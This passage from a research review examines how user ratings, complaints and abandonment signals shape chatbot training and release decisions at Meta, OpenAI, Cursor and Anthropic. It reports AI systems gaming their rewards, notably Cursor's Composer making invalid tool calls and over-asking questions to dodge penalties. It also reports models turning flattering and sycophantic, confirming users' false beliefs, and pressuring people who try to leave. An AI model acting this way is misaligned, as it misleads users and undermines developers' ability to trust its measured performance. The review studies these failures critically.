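Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, and this less obvious change may matter more. In one comparison, a user said they were unhappy. Both chatbots offered to talk about it, but the original ended by asking what was on the user's mind, while the heart-trained one ended with encouragement and a list of resources. A reply that doesn't end with a question gives the user less of an opening to say what is wrong, so training for approval could also reduce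 the number of complaints in the chat.

Han and colleagues report neither thumbs-down rates nor retention from the live test. The extra hearts could have come with more irritation among people whom the chatbot kept dismissing. The study also does not show that training a chatbot to get hearts improves retention, which was one reason for choosing hearts.

As a remedy, the researchers suggested rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores well for helpfulness. The model would then be rewarded for a goodbye only when the user was really leaving. They left this for future work.

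### Why another Meta team held back

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters, which people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team decided against training the model directly on user reactions. They trained smaller models to predict five things a user might do after a reply: write back within ten minutes, give a heart, give a thumbs-up, give a thumbs-down, or leave written feedback.

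The team ended up using only two of these predictions, the ones for writing back and the thumbs-up. It dropped both negative signals, the thumbs-down and written feedback. The two predictions it kept had a minor role, helping to rank candidate replies when the team picked examples for the model to imitate. The main reward came from trained annotators who compared pairs of replies.

Nie and colleagues give four reasons for keeping user reactions out of reinforcement learning:

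- Users tend not to rate an early clarifying question, but do rate the final answer. A model that predicts thumbs therefore favours long answers over questions.
- Thumbs-ups cluster at the end of conversations, where thanks and flattery are common.
- The ratio of thumbs-ups to thumbs-downs varies between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model can predict the rating from the activity without judging the reply.
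- A rating often reflects the mood of the earlier conversation more than the reply it is attached to.

The second is the same pattern that produced Meta AI's goodbyes. The last would affect complaints just as badly, because a user who gives the tenth message a thumbs-down may have been annoyed since the fourth.

The team also learned from its twelfth version, V12, not to trust a reward model too far. Before a release, they measured how often their reward models ranked the new version's replies above the old version's. Successful versions usually won 50–65% of these comparisons. V12 won 70.7% according to the reward model trained on users' conversations, but only 43.7% according to one trained on conversations inside the company. In live use, V12 had almost no effect on how regularly people visited and reduced their use of the characters by 2.9%. It also began using far more emojis. The team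 now treats a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two reward models, as a warning.

Seven of the eight versions that Meta released to the public raised engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest increases were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much they used them. Engagement was the declared goal, so the method worked by that measure. But engagement doesn't measure whether people were better off, since users may also stay out of anger or curiosity, as De Freitas and colleagues found when chatbots pressured users who said goodbye.

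Reports have a separate role in this system, closer to auditing. When users report a character, people at Meta may review it by hand.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI gave user reactions more influence over its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The company included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in the training reward and also relied on users' reactions to decide whether to release the update.

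In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe how the company chose the update. Their New York Times investigation is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers built many candidates, kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety, and tested those on some of ChatGPT's users. A version known internally as HH stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily.

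HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". The team thought HH was too inclined to prolong conversations and praised users excessively. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI, however, says that some testers thought the model felt slightly off and some were more worried about its tone and style, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing.

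The company's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh good metrics against a few people's unease. It released the model because the users who had tried it liked it.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Complaints started at once. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality* (Nolan, 2025) reported that users objected to the chatbot's relentless enthusiasm. One user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI spent the weekend watching how people used the model and what they said about it, and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

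OpenAI lists several changes in the update, including the new thumbs ratings, better use of memory, and fresher data. Each had looked good alone, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had put too much weight on the exchanges users liked. Neither account includes a test of the same update without the thumbs ratings, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed to the problem.

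User feedback thus helped cause the fault, helped it get through the release check, and then exposed it within a weekend. Users exposed it by writing that the model was absurdly flattering, which a thumbs-up rate can't express, and by sharing screenshots, such as the one of the cereal cafe, that showed the problem without statistics. The complaints also probably came from different people. An A/B test averages over everybody in it, while the public complaints came from ChatGPT's most vocal users. Most people may have liked HH while a minority hated it, in which case both signals were accurate.

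The complaints also seem to have indicated the change in the model better than its level of sycophancy. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. GG had been the default for about a month without an outcry that forced OpenAI to withdraw it. This fits the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, in which people disliked extra sycophancy but put up with the usual amount.

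An earlier warning came in March, when Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from users who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. These users were delighted, so they had no reason to press thumbs-down. The company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but the company was not searching conversations for signs of distress.

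Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. We can't tell from these cases how much harm any one update did. But some of the people the reporters describe came back every day for hours at a time, and they would count as successes in a test that rewards daily return.

### What OpenAI has said since

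OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. In a longer account on 2 May, the company said it would now treat deception, unreliability, personality problems and similar issues as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also added sycophancy tests to its release checks and planned an early phase in which volunteers would comment directly on a new model.

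These changes keep user ratings in training but give them less influence over releases. Under the new rules, the testers' unease about HH could have blocked its release.

In August 2025, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* said that the company does not measure success by time spent or clicks, but does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That assumption is reasonable for someone who returns each month for help with a spreadsheet, but weaker for daily return, the measure on which HH did well. The trial by Zhao and colleagues weakens it further, because long-standing users benefited most from a break.

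Commercial pressure has also worked against making models less flattering. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, and users who missed the old model protested. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users and pointed them to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

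Altman then asked for "better use of user signals" in a December memo, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*. They report that Altman thinks the company has dealt with the worst effects of the approach and can now enjoy its benefits. One person who had worked on GPT-4o described its effect on daily use as a "wow" bump.

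Many of these signals came from comparisons rather than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed users two replies side by side and recorded which one they preferred. Schechner and colleagues add that early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on user signals showed little improvement in the company's tests of science and reasoning. They also report that some employees had warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe.

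As with asking users at random, the results depend less on who likes to complain, but a user who enjoys flattery can still choose the flattering reply.

OpenAI has since reported much less sycophancy in GPT-5. *Egy korszak véget ér*, an October 2026 article on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, gives the company's figures. In targeted tests, sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5. In early measurements of real use, they fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. These results suggest that companies can reduce sycophancy once they measure it directly. It is unclear from them how much weight user ratings had in GPT-5's training.

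### Cursor's coding model

Programming should suit this kind of training better than conversation does, because the user has a definite aim and can often see within an hour whether the code works. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, published in March 2026 by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its Composer model on programmers' live reactions. The company deploys a version of Composer, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it for regressions and releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours.

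In an A/B test, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The model also responded 10.3% faster, so shorter waits may explain some of the drop in dissatisfied messages.

The surviving edits are useful evidence because a pleasant tone is unlikely to persuade a programmer to keep broken code. The measure still misses faults that nobody has noticed yet, because code with those faults also survives.

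Cursor's model, Composer, learned to avoid negative feedback by making invalid tool calls. A tool call is a request in a fixed format that the model must make to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded any training example with an invalid call, so Composer never received a bad score when it made one on a task it was likely to fail.

As an invented example, suppose an edit scores +1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user rejects it, and Composer has a 30% chance of success on a hard task. An honest attempt then scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average. A broken call removes the example from the data, which is in effect a score of 0. Breaking the call therefore scores higher than trying, unless the company penalizes it. Cursor did so by counting broken calls as failures.

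The other trick was harder to tell apart from good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could not be penalised for code it didn't write. It began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is vague, but the reward never gave it a reason to stop asking. The share of replies with edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

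Users' silence already leaves gaps in the record of harm, and in Cursor's case, the model itself created gaps exactly where it failed. A companion chatbot could do something similar if the company trained it only on rated conversations. An upset user who left without rating the conversation would not affect the model's score, while one who stayed to complain would lower it, so the score could rise if the model drove away the users most likely to complain.

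Clarifying questions became too common in Composer, where asking one avoided a penalty, and too rare in Meta AI, where asking one did not attract a heart. Both changes had little to do with how much users needed the questions.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks easier to catch than training in a simulation. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users who want their work done will object, and their objections alert developers to the trick. The argument assumes, as they acknowledge, that the reward captures what users want. It also assumes that users mind the trick. Programmers mind when the code doesn't appear, but many of the people who tried HH enjoyed it. Cursor caught Composer asking too many questions by monitoring how often it made edits, a measure that works even if nobody complains.

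### Training targets and release checks

The cases above suggest that a company should choose which user reactions to act on differently for training than for release.

| Signal | As a training target | As a release check |
|---|---|---|
| Positive reactions | Easy to predict, but the model learns whatever accompanies approval, such as farewells and flattery | Good at forecasting popularity, but passed GPT-4o's sycophantic update |
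| Negative reactions | The model may learn to avoid being judged | Can expose faults that many users notice, but misses rare ones and welcome ones |
| Return rates | Slow, and hard to trace to a particular reply | Can show that people are giving up on a product, but counts dependence as success |

Positive reactions are the most tempting target because training can readily increase them. Meta could predict hearts almost perfectly and increased them by more than a quarter. But the helpfulness score fell 16% at the heavier weight on hearts and only 4% at the lighter one, so a small weight makes sense. Meta's character team was more cautious, using reactions to help choose good examples without training the model to maximize them directly.

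Negative reactions provide information that hearts don't, since a missing heart can mean anything. But training a model to reduce them is still risky, because it can do so either by doing better work or by doing less of the work that people complain about. Cursor could address this by penalising broken calls, which software can detect, but no comparable test can identify when a chatbot has changed the subject to avoid giving bad news.

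Negative reactions are more useful as a release check, though their rarity limits them. Suppose that thumbs-downs are as rare as Meta's hearts, and that the old and new versions each write a million replies. Each version would then receive about 1,000 thumbs-downs, and chance alone would often make the two counts differ by 45 or so. If the new version gave 200 dangerous replies and users downvoted a tenth of them, that would add 20 thumbs-downs, too few to notice in the total. Staff who read the downvoted replies might still find the dangerous ones, because 20 in 1,000 are much easier to spot than 200 in a million.

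Return rates cover everyone, including people who never rate anything, so they can reveal abandonment that rating buttons miss. However, Han and colleagues warn that long-term outcomes such as retention are much harder to predict from individual replies, which makes them awkward to train on. A fall in return rates is a good reason to investigate a new version. But the company can't tell from the count whether people came back for help or because they couldn't stop, so a rise is a poor reason to release a new version.

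In two of these failures, there was a warning sign before the public saw the model, because measures of its quality disagreed. Users liked HH but the testers did not, and Meta's two reward models rated V12 in opposite ways. Averaging such measures would have hidden the disagreement. If each measure could have held up a release on its own, as OpenAI now promises for its testers' judgement, somebody would have had to find out why they differed.

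## What conversation logs show about unreported harm

Finding unreported harm takes more reading than a company's staff could manage, but language models can do much of the reading. Two studies from 2026 used Claude models to label large collections of conversations, one with Claude and one with ChatGPT. If the labels are right, comparing them with users' ratings or complaints shows what those signals miss.

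### Three kinds of disempowerment

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Claude might leave people with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that don't reflect their own values. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could wrongly tell them that the land is scrub, persuade them that wildlife matters less than they had thought, or write a public comment that misstates their position.

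Transcripts rarely reveal what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for each kind of harm.

| Potential | What happens in the conversation | Example of a severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot confirms or supplies false beliefs | It agrees that there is a government plot |
| Value judgment distortion | The user leaves moral judgments to the chatbot | The user trusts only the chatbot's ethical guidance |
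| Action distortion | The user leaves value-laden decisions or actions to the chatbot | The user lets it make decisions in many areas of life |

The study used a random sample of about 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical work, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the potential for each kind of harm as none, mild, moderate or severe. Where it found moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written.

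Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations. The other two kinds of severe potential were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

Opus found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (roughly 720 in the sample) and signs that they had acted against their values in 0.018% (roughly 270). It found no cases of distorted value judgments. Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to the conversation to mention it.

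The classifier's mistakes could also make the rates too high. The researchers compared its grades with one person's grades for 50 conversations. The grades matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure overstates the classifier's reliability, since the one-level difference between mild and moderate decides whether a conversation counts. The researchers also deliberately included many severe cases, so the test is weak evidence about false alarms in ordinary conversations. If the classifier wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two thirds of the reported rate for reality distortion.

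This weakness comes partly from privacy rules. Nobody read the conversations in the December sample, so the researchers checked the classifier on conversations that users had shared with Anthropic by rating them. They caution against treating their rates as precise. The large difference between the rates for relationships and software is more reliable than either rate alone, unless the classifier makes many more false alarms in personal conversations.

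### What users approved of

To see whether users objected to these conversations, Sharma and colleagues applied the same classifier to 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. For each of the three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up than that average. The pattern held across subjects, so it doesn't merely reflect people rating personal conversations more kindly than technical ones.

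Among conversations with signs of actual harm, approval was above average where users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they had acted or made judgments against their own values.

This split results partly from how the classifier detects harm. It usually detects that an action went against someone's values because the person says so, for example by writing "it wasn't me" about a message Claude had drafted. People who write this are unlikely to press thumbs-up. Someone who sent a similar message but regretted it only after closing the chat would not appear in this group. Signs of false belief, by contrast, include gratitude, such as "you've opened my eyes". The ratings therefore show that people who voice regret tend to disapprove, but not that people disapprove of harmful actions in general. The result for value judgments is weaker still, because the researchers found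 no confirmed examples for checking that part of the classifier.

Even so, staff who read downvoted conversations could find the regretted messages and work out what Claude had done wrong. They would be much less likely to find the false beliefs, because those users were mostly pleased. In a group of about 50 conversations, users had come to believe conspiracy theories and similar claims, and some had ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements. Most of them still held the beliefs. Training on the ratings would discourage Claude from writing messages that people regret sending, but encourage it to confirm delusions.

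A delayed rating would probably catch more of the regretted actions than the false beliefs. Someone whose message gets them blocked by an ex-partner soon discovers the mistake, but someone who believes that neighbours are watching them may interpret each new event as further proof.

The ratings have other limits. Each applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that challenged them. The approval rate doesn't show how many of the people harmed gave any rating, and even the December sample might be too small to measure this. It contained about 1,140 conversations with severe reality distortion potential, so if users downvote one in a thousand of these, Anthropic would expect to find about one downvote.

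The researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to score helpful, honest and harmless replies highly. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the reward model to choose among the answers. This did not reduce the share of disempowering answers or substantially raise it. The reward model did not favour disempowering answers as strongly as the thumbs ratings suggest users do, but training on it would probably not remove the behaviour.

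### A rise in the ratings archive

Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than unrated ones, so Sharma and colleagues used the rated ones to look for changes over time. The share of these conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about the same time, so an auditor might easily have blamed the new models for the rise.

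The researchers don't attribute the rise in disempowerment potential to a new model alone. The rise was gradual and lasted several months, whereas a change caused only by a new model should appear soon after its release. A growing share of the rated conversations concerned risky subjects such as mental health and relationships, but this can't explain the whole rise, because disempowerment potential also rose within those subjects. More users also showed signs of vulnerability, but the researchers can't tell from the archive whether users were in greater distress, more willing to confide in Claude, or more likely to rate their conversations.

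Better models can also produce such a rise by giving users less to complain about. Suppose a company receives 1,000 ratings in a month, of which 400 are complaints about broken code and 20, or 2%, are ratings of conversations that encouraged a delusion. If a new model halves the number of code complaints and nothing else changes, the conversations that encouraged a delusion make up 20 of 800 ratings, or 2.5%. Their share has risen by a quarter, although the chatbot encourages no more delusions than before. Sharma and colleagues sampled about 42,857 rated conversations from each full month, regardless of how many users had submitted, so their data show changes in shares but not in totals.

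Approval rose over the same period, from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, so a company that tracked only the share of thumbs-up would have seen an improvement. Classifying the rated conversations revealed a possible problem that the ratings did not. Feedback data works well as this kind of warning, but finding the cause would require other evidence, such as random samples of all conversations from before and after the release, or replies from the old and new models to the same prompts.

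### Failures without a complaint

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, counted how often ChatGPT users objected when something went wrong. They used 100,000 English conversations from the WildChat collection, dated April 2023 to May 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 identified a failure in 62,557 of them.

| Type of failure | How the user responded | Conversations | Share of failures |
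|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Noticed the problem and reacted, for example by correcting the chatbot | 7,632 | 12% |
| Invisible | Did not notice, or did not react | 49,368 | 79% |
| Mixed | Reacted to some problems but missed others | 5,557 | 9% |

Potts and Sudhof conclude that a company watching for complaints and corrections would catch only 12% of failures. Conversations with mixed failures also contain complaints, so the company could notice something wrong in about 21% of failed conversations. The study counts complaints made in the chat but has no data on how many users pressed a thumbs-down button.

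The failures also cover a much wider range than the harms Sharma and colleagues studied. Potts and Sudhof describe a confidence trap, in which the chatbot confidently states something false and the user accepts it. In a silent mismatch, the chatbot answers a different question from the one the user meant. The most common type is the walkaway, in which the conversation ends with the user's goal apparently unmet. The invisible category therefore includes both people who never noticed a problem and people who noticed one and left without saying so.

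The 79% figure depends heavily on conversation length. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message. These users had no later message in which to object to the reply, so nearly every failure in these conversations counts as invisible. In longer conversations, Potts and Sudhof found that 50% of failures were invisible. That is a better estimate of how often people who are still talking to the chatbot let a failure pass.

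The number of conversations that really failed is also uncertain. Potts and Sudhof used AI models to assess the conversations because many were too technical for a person to check quickly. Three models tagged each conversation for 63 signals, such as a factual error or a frustrated user. Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then each classified the conversation as failed or not, using only a summary of the tags.

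On a test set of 10,000 conversations, the two advanced models' decisions had a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, which is high. But both models were reading the same summary, which included tags from both of them, so they could agree by making the same mistake. When they judged the conversations directly, kappa fell to 0.62. For walkaways, the most common type of failure, it fell from 0.81 to 0.16, little better than chance.

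The sample also leaves out conversations labeled explicit or adversarial in WildChat. Many were sexual or were attempts to get around the chatbot's safety rules. The results therefore provide little evidence about unwanted sexual messages and other problems common in companion apps.

### The same prompts with newer models

These conversations took place when ChatGPT used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. To see whether the results still apply, Potts and Sudhof had four newer models reply to the user messages from 2,000 conversations that each contained only one. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original replies to less than 10% for the newer models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

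Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but that was almost inevitable because there was no user to respond to the new replies. The lower failure rate is more informative, although the replies Opus 4.6 judged included its own. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave users more than they had asked for in 27.9% of its replies, compared with 17.2% of the original ones.

The original failure rate of 41.7% is hard to reconcile with the 63% rate in the full sample. If 41.7% of all single-message conversations had failed, about 98% of the longer ones would also have to have failed for the overall rate to reach 63%. This is another reason to trust the direction of the results more than the exact percentages.

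Potts and Sudhof also found that visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can often test an answer and are more likely to know when it is wrong. Software made up about 40% of the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, but had one of the lowest rates of disempowerment potential. Comparing the two studies is risky because they measure different problems in different products. But if the pattern holds, the propensity to report is highest in a subject where this kind of harm is rare, and a company that used complaint counts to decide which subject to work on could easily choose the wrong one.

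### Good and bad abandonment

Counting a walkaway as a failure assumes that the person who left still needed something. People who evaluated search engines long made a similar assumption about users who didn't click on any results. *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (Li, Huffman and Tokuda, 2009) argued that many of these users had found what they wanted on the results page, and called this good abandonment.

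The researchers sampled Google searches after which the user clicked nothing and didn't search again for 24 hours. They judged whether a results page could in principle have answered each one. A page can answer "1 USD in GBP", but it can't satisfy someone who types "free ringtones" and wants a download. The share of these abandoned searches that a page could have answered ranged from 19% on computers in Japan to 55% on phones in the United States. These are upper limits, because Google's page didn't always contain the answer, and the researchers couldn't ask users whether they were satisfied.

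In *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search* (2016), Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues later tried to recognise good abandonment from people's behaviour. They asked 60 people to look up simple facts on a phone and rate their satisfaction, and had paid online workers judge thousands of abandoned searches from a digital assistant. People who swiped more tended to be slightly less satisfied, but total time on the page had no significant relationship with satisfaction. A long visit can mean careful reading or a fruitless search. A model that combined gestures with estimates of what people had read was 75% accurate. The workers agreed only moderately about who was satisfied (kappa 0.46).

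Search pages with AI-written answers make the problem more common, since the answer often removes any need to click. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's approach, in which trained judges watched recordings of complete search sessions. They decided that 53.2% of 1,895 abandoned searches had succeeded. The sample deliberately included many difficult sessions, so this is not the share in ordinary use. Still, a rule that counted every abandoned search as a failure would have been wrong for more than half of those in the sample.

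Microsoft then trained a model to predict the judges' decisions. The model classifies an abandoned search as successful if the person engaged with the page, didn't scan far down it and didn't reword the search in a way that suggested a struggle. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, was 0.68, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.45 for an older rule.

If the model were 68% accurate on both successes and failures in this sample, about a third of the searches it marked as failures would have satisfied the user. That is too unreliable for judging a single user, but it can help in an A/B test, where the errors should be similar in both groups unless the new version changes how people scroll or read. In one of Microsoft's tests, a new ranking model increased clicks but reduced predicted good abandonment. The team might have released it if they had counted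 only clicks, but they decided to investigate further.

Hwang and colleagues compared their measure with the number of sessions per user in 12 experiments. The two moved in the same direction in seven experiments and in opposite directions in one, and the comparison was unclear in the other four. This is weak support for using the measure on chatbots, because sessions per user is itself a measure of engagement. The judges also inferred success from the recordings without asking the users.

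### Voice assistants and silence

Smart speakers have no clicks or scrolling to analyse, as Hashemi, Williams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Measuring User Satisfaction on Smart Speaker Intelligent Assistants*. Amazon's Alexa therefore relied on what people said and when they stopped. Under the rules given in *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (2019), a session counts as a failure if the user says "stop" after Alexa plays the wrong song, or leaves after Alexa says it can't find an artist. A session with no sign of trouble counts as a success.

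That rule makes sense for music because someone who hears the wrong song will usually interrupt it. Under the same rule, a chatbot's convincing but false answer would count as a success if the user left satisfied.

A company can also ask some users directly. *Large-scale Hybrid Approach for Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Agents* (2020) describes a system that asks for feedback after some interactions and trains a model on the answers to predict satisfaction with the rest. As with reward models, any bias in who answers carries over into the predictions.

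Researchers can also look at what people do after they leave. Apple researchers Xiu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants*, found that people who received unhelpful responses waited longer before using the assistant again or used it less. A conversation followed by an unusually long absence is therefore more suspicious than one that just ends without a goodbye. But people also stay away because they are on holiday or no longer need help.

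### Telling them apart in chatbots

A chatbot gives its whole answer in the conversation, so satisfied and dissatisfied users can leave in the same way. *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024) notes that this makes users' behaviour harder to interpret than in ordinary search. Some people also leave because they were interrupted or were never looking for anything in particular, as *Query Abandonment Prediction with Recurrent Neural Models of Mouse Cursor Movements* (2021) observes about search.

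Developers handle this uncertainty in incompatible ways. *TRACE* (2026), a method for finding faults in AI agents, treats an abrupt end to a session as strong evidence of dissatisfaction, equal to a thumbs-down. Alexa's rules would count many of the same endings as successes. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which classifies programmers' messages to a coding assistant, adds a "cannot judge" label for messages that don't indicate how the user felt, such as a new error message pasted in without comment. A company that used this label for abandoned conversations would at least know how many it couldn't interpret.

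Most people leave chatbots without saying goodbye, but De Freitas and colleagues found that farewells became more common as conversations grew longer. Among the most engaged users, more than half of conversations included one. A silent exit is therefore normal after two messages but more unusual after a long, friendly conversation. Even then, it doesn't prove that the person was unhappy, since De Freitas and colleagues did not compare the satisfaction of people who said goodbye with that of people who didn't.

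Dissatisfaction can also be hard to detect in users who continue the conversation. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could detect it from the user's next message, using 107 conversations in which ChatGPT users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. The metric was average precision, the share of flagged messages that followed a dissatisfying reply, averaged over stricter and looser detector settings. Random guessing would score 17.8%. The best method scored about 33%, and GPT-5.1 scored 26% when it saw only the user's message.

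Dissatisfaction is hard to detect partly because dissatisfied people often just continue with the task. One user asked for an Instagram profile for a shop selling Apple Watches, disliked the result and replied only "SHORTER". Some methods did better when they could compare a message with the user's previous one, because a sudden change in length or style can indicate annoyance. One method's score rose from 20.0% to 32.8%. But adding ChatGPT's reply lowered GPT-5.1's score to 20%, apparently because it sometimes misclassified an ordinary change of subject as dissatisfaction.

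The dataset is small, and every example needs a next message, so it can't be used to study users who left after a bad reply. Microsoft's approach comes closer to measuring abandonment. A chatbot company could adapt it by having judges review complete conversations, including abandoned ones. It would also need to ask some of the users who left what had happened, because a judge can mistake a polite exit for a satisfied one. Even accurate answers would only show whether users were satisfied. A user who left happy with a false belief would still count as a good abandonment unless someone also checked what the chatbot had told them.

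## Surveys and complaints: who speaks up

Conversation logs record what people typed, so they miss anyone who felt uneasy and said nothing. Surveys give those people a chance to report it. Other users complain through channels the company doesn't control, such as app stores, forums and regulators. Both sources have their own selection biases, but they include some people who don't use the thumbs-down button.

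### How many young users notice a problem

The surveys that ask about bad experiences with chatbots mostly concern children and teenagers. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that advises families on technology, surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. Its *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) reports that 72% had used an AI companion. Robb, one of the survey's authors, puts the number of users at 758, and Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) reports that 34% of users had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did. The survey's definition of a companion could include ChatGPT and Claude, so the 34% doesn't describe apps like Replika alone.

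For *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), Common Sense Media asked a narrower question in March 2026. It asked 823 chatbot users aged 9 to 17 whether a chatbot had ever said or shown them something they felt wasn't OK or wasn't meant for someone their age. Of these users, 17% said yes, and 8% said it had happened more than once.

Two other surveys each gave young people a list of specific experiences. Herbert, Lister and colleagues (2026) surveyed Australian children for the regulator eSafety in *Talking to machines*. Their list included insults, sexual images, harmful advice and attempts to control the child. Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily* describes an American survey that listed 13 risks.

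| Survey | Who answered | Experience | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | 758 American companion users aged 13–17 | Felt uncomfortable with something the companion said or did | 34% |
| Common Sense Media, 2026 | 823 American chatbot users aged 9–17 | Saw something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for their age | 17% |
| Herbert and colleagues | 1,539 Australian chatbot users aged 10–17 | At least one harmful or inappropriate interaction from a list | 20% |
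| Florida Atlantic University | 3,466 Americans aged 13–17 | At least one of 13 risks | 47% |

The university's release describes the 47% as a share of users in one place and as a share of all the teenagers surveyed in another. Of the teenagers surveyed, 60% had used a chatbot, so if the second description is right, the share among users was about 78%.

Question wording probably explains much of the spread. A long list of events reminds people of things they had forgotten, and it includes events that didn't bother them. In the Australian survey, 8% of users said a chatbot had tried to keep them talking when they wanted to stop, which some may have found funny. Herbert and colleagues asked about feelings separately. Almost half of users (47%) had felt something negative because of a chatbot, but the most common feelings were confusion (36%) and annoyance, frustration or anger (26%). Only 14%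 had felt unsafe or uncomfortable.

Asking users what happened is more useful to an auditor than asking how they felt, because it can reveal harm they didn't mind, though not harm they didn't notice. Common Sense Media similarly warned that although 66% of companion users had never felt uncomfortable, their conversations weren't necessarily safe.

These percentages count people rather than conversations, so they don't measure how often conversations go wrong. Suppose one conversation in a thousand goes wrong, at random, and a teenager has 200 conversations in a year. The chance of at least one bad conversation is then 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. An alarming survey figure can therefore come from a problem that is rare in the logs. With only 20 conversations, the chance is 2%, so the survey figure also rises when people simply use chatbots more.

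### Telling an adult and telling the company

Common Sense Media asked the children who had seen something that wasn't OK whether they told a trusted adult the last time it happened. A third (33%) had, 53% had not, and 14% preferred not to say. These percentages describe only about 140 children, so chance could have moved them a good deal. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) × d / n)

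Here p is the share, n is the number of people, and d is the design effect, which measures how much precision a survey loses through its sampling and weighting. The design effect was 1.77 for the whole survey. If d was the same for these 140 children, the margin of error is about 10 points for the 33% and 11 points for the 53%. The true share who told an adult could plausibly be from 23% to 43%.

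If all the children who declined to answer had told an adult, the share would be 47%, and if none had, it would stay at 33%. The survey recruited children through their parents, with a cumulative response rate of about 4%. Children who talk openly with their parents may have been more likely to take part, in which case the survey overstates how many tell an adult.

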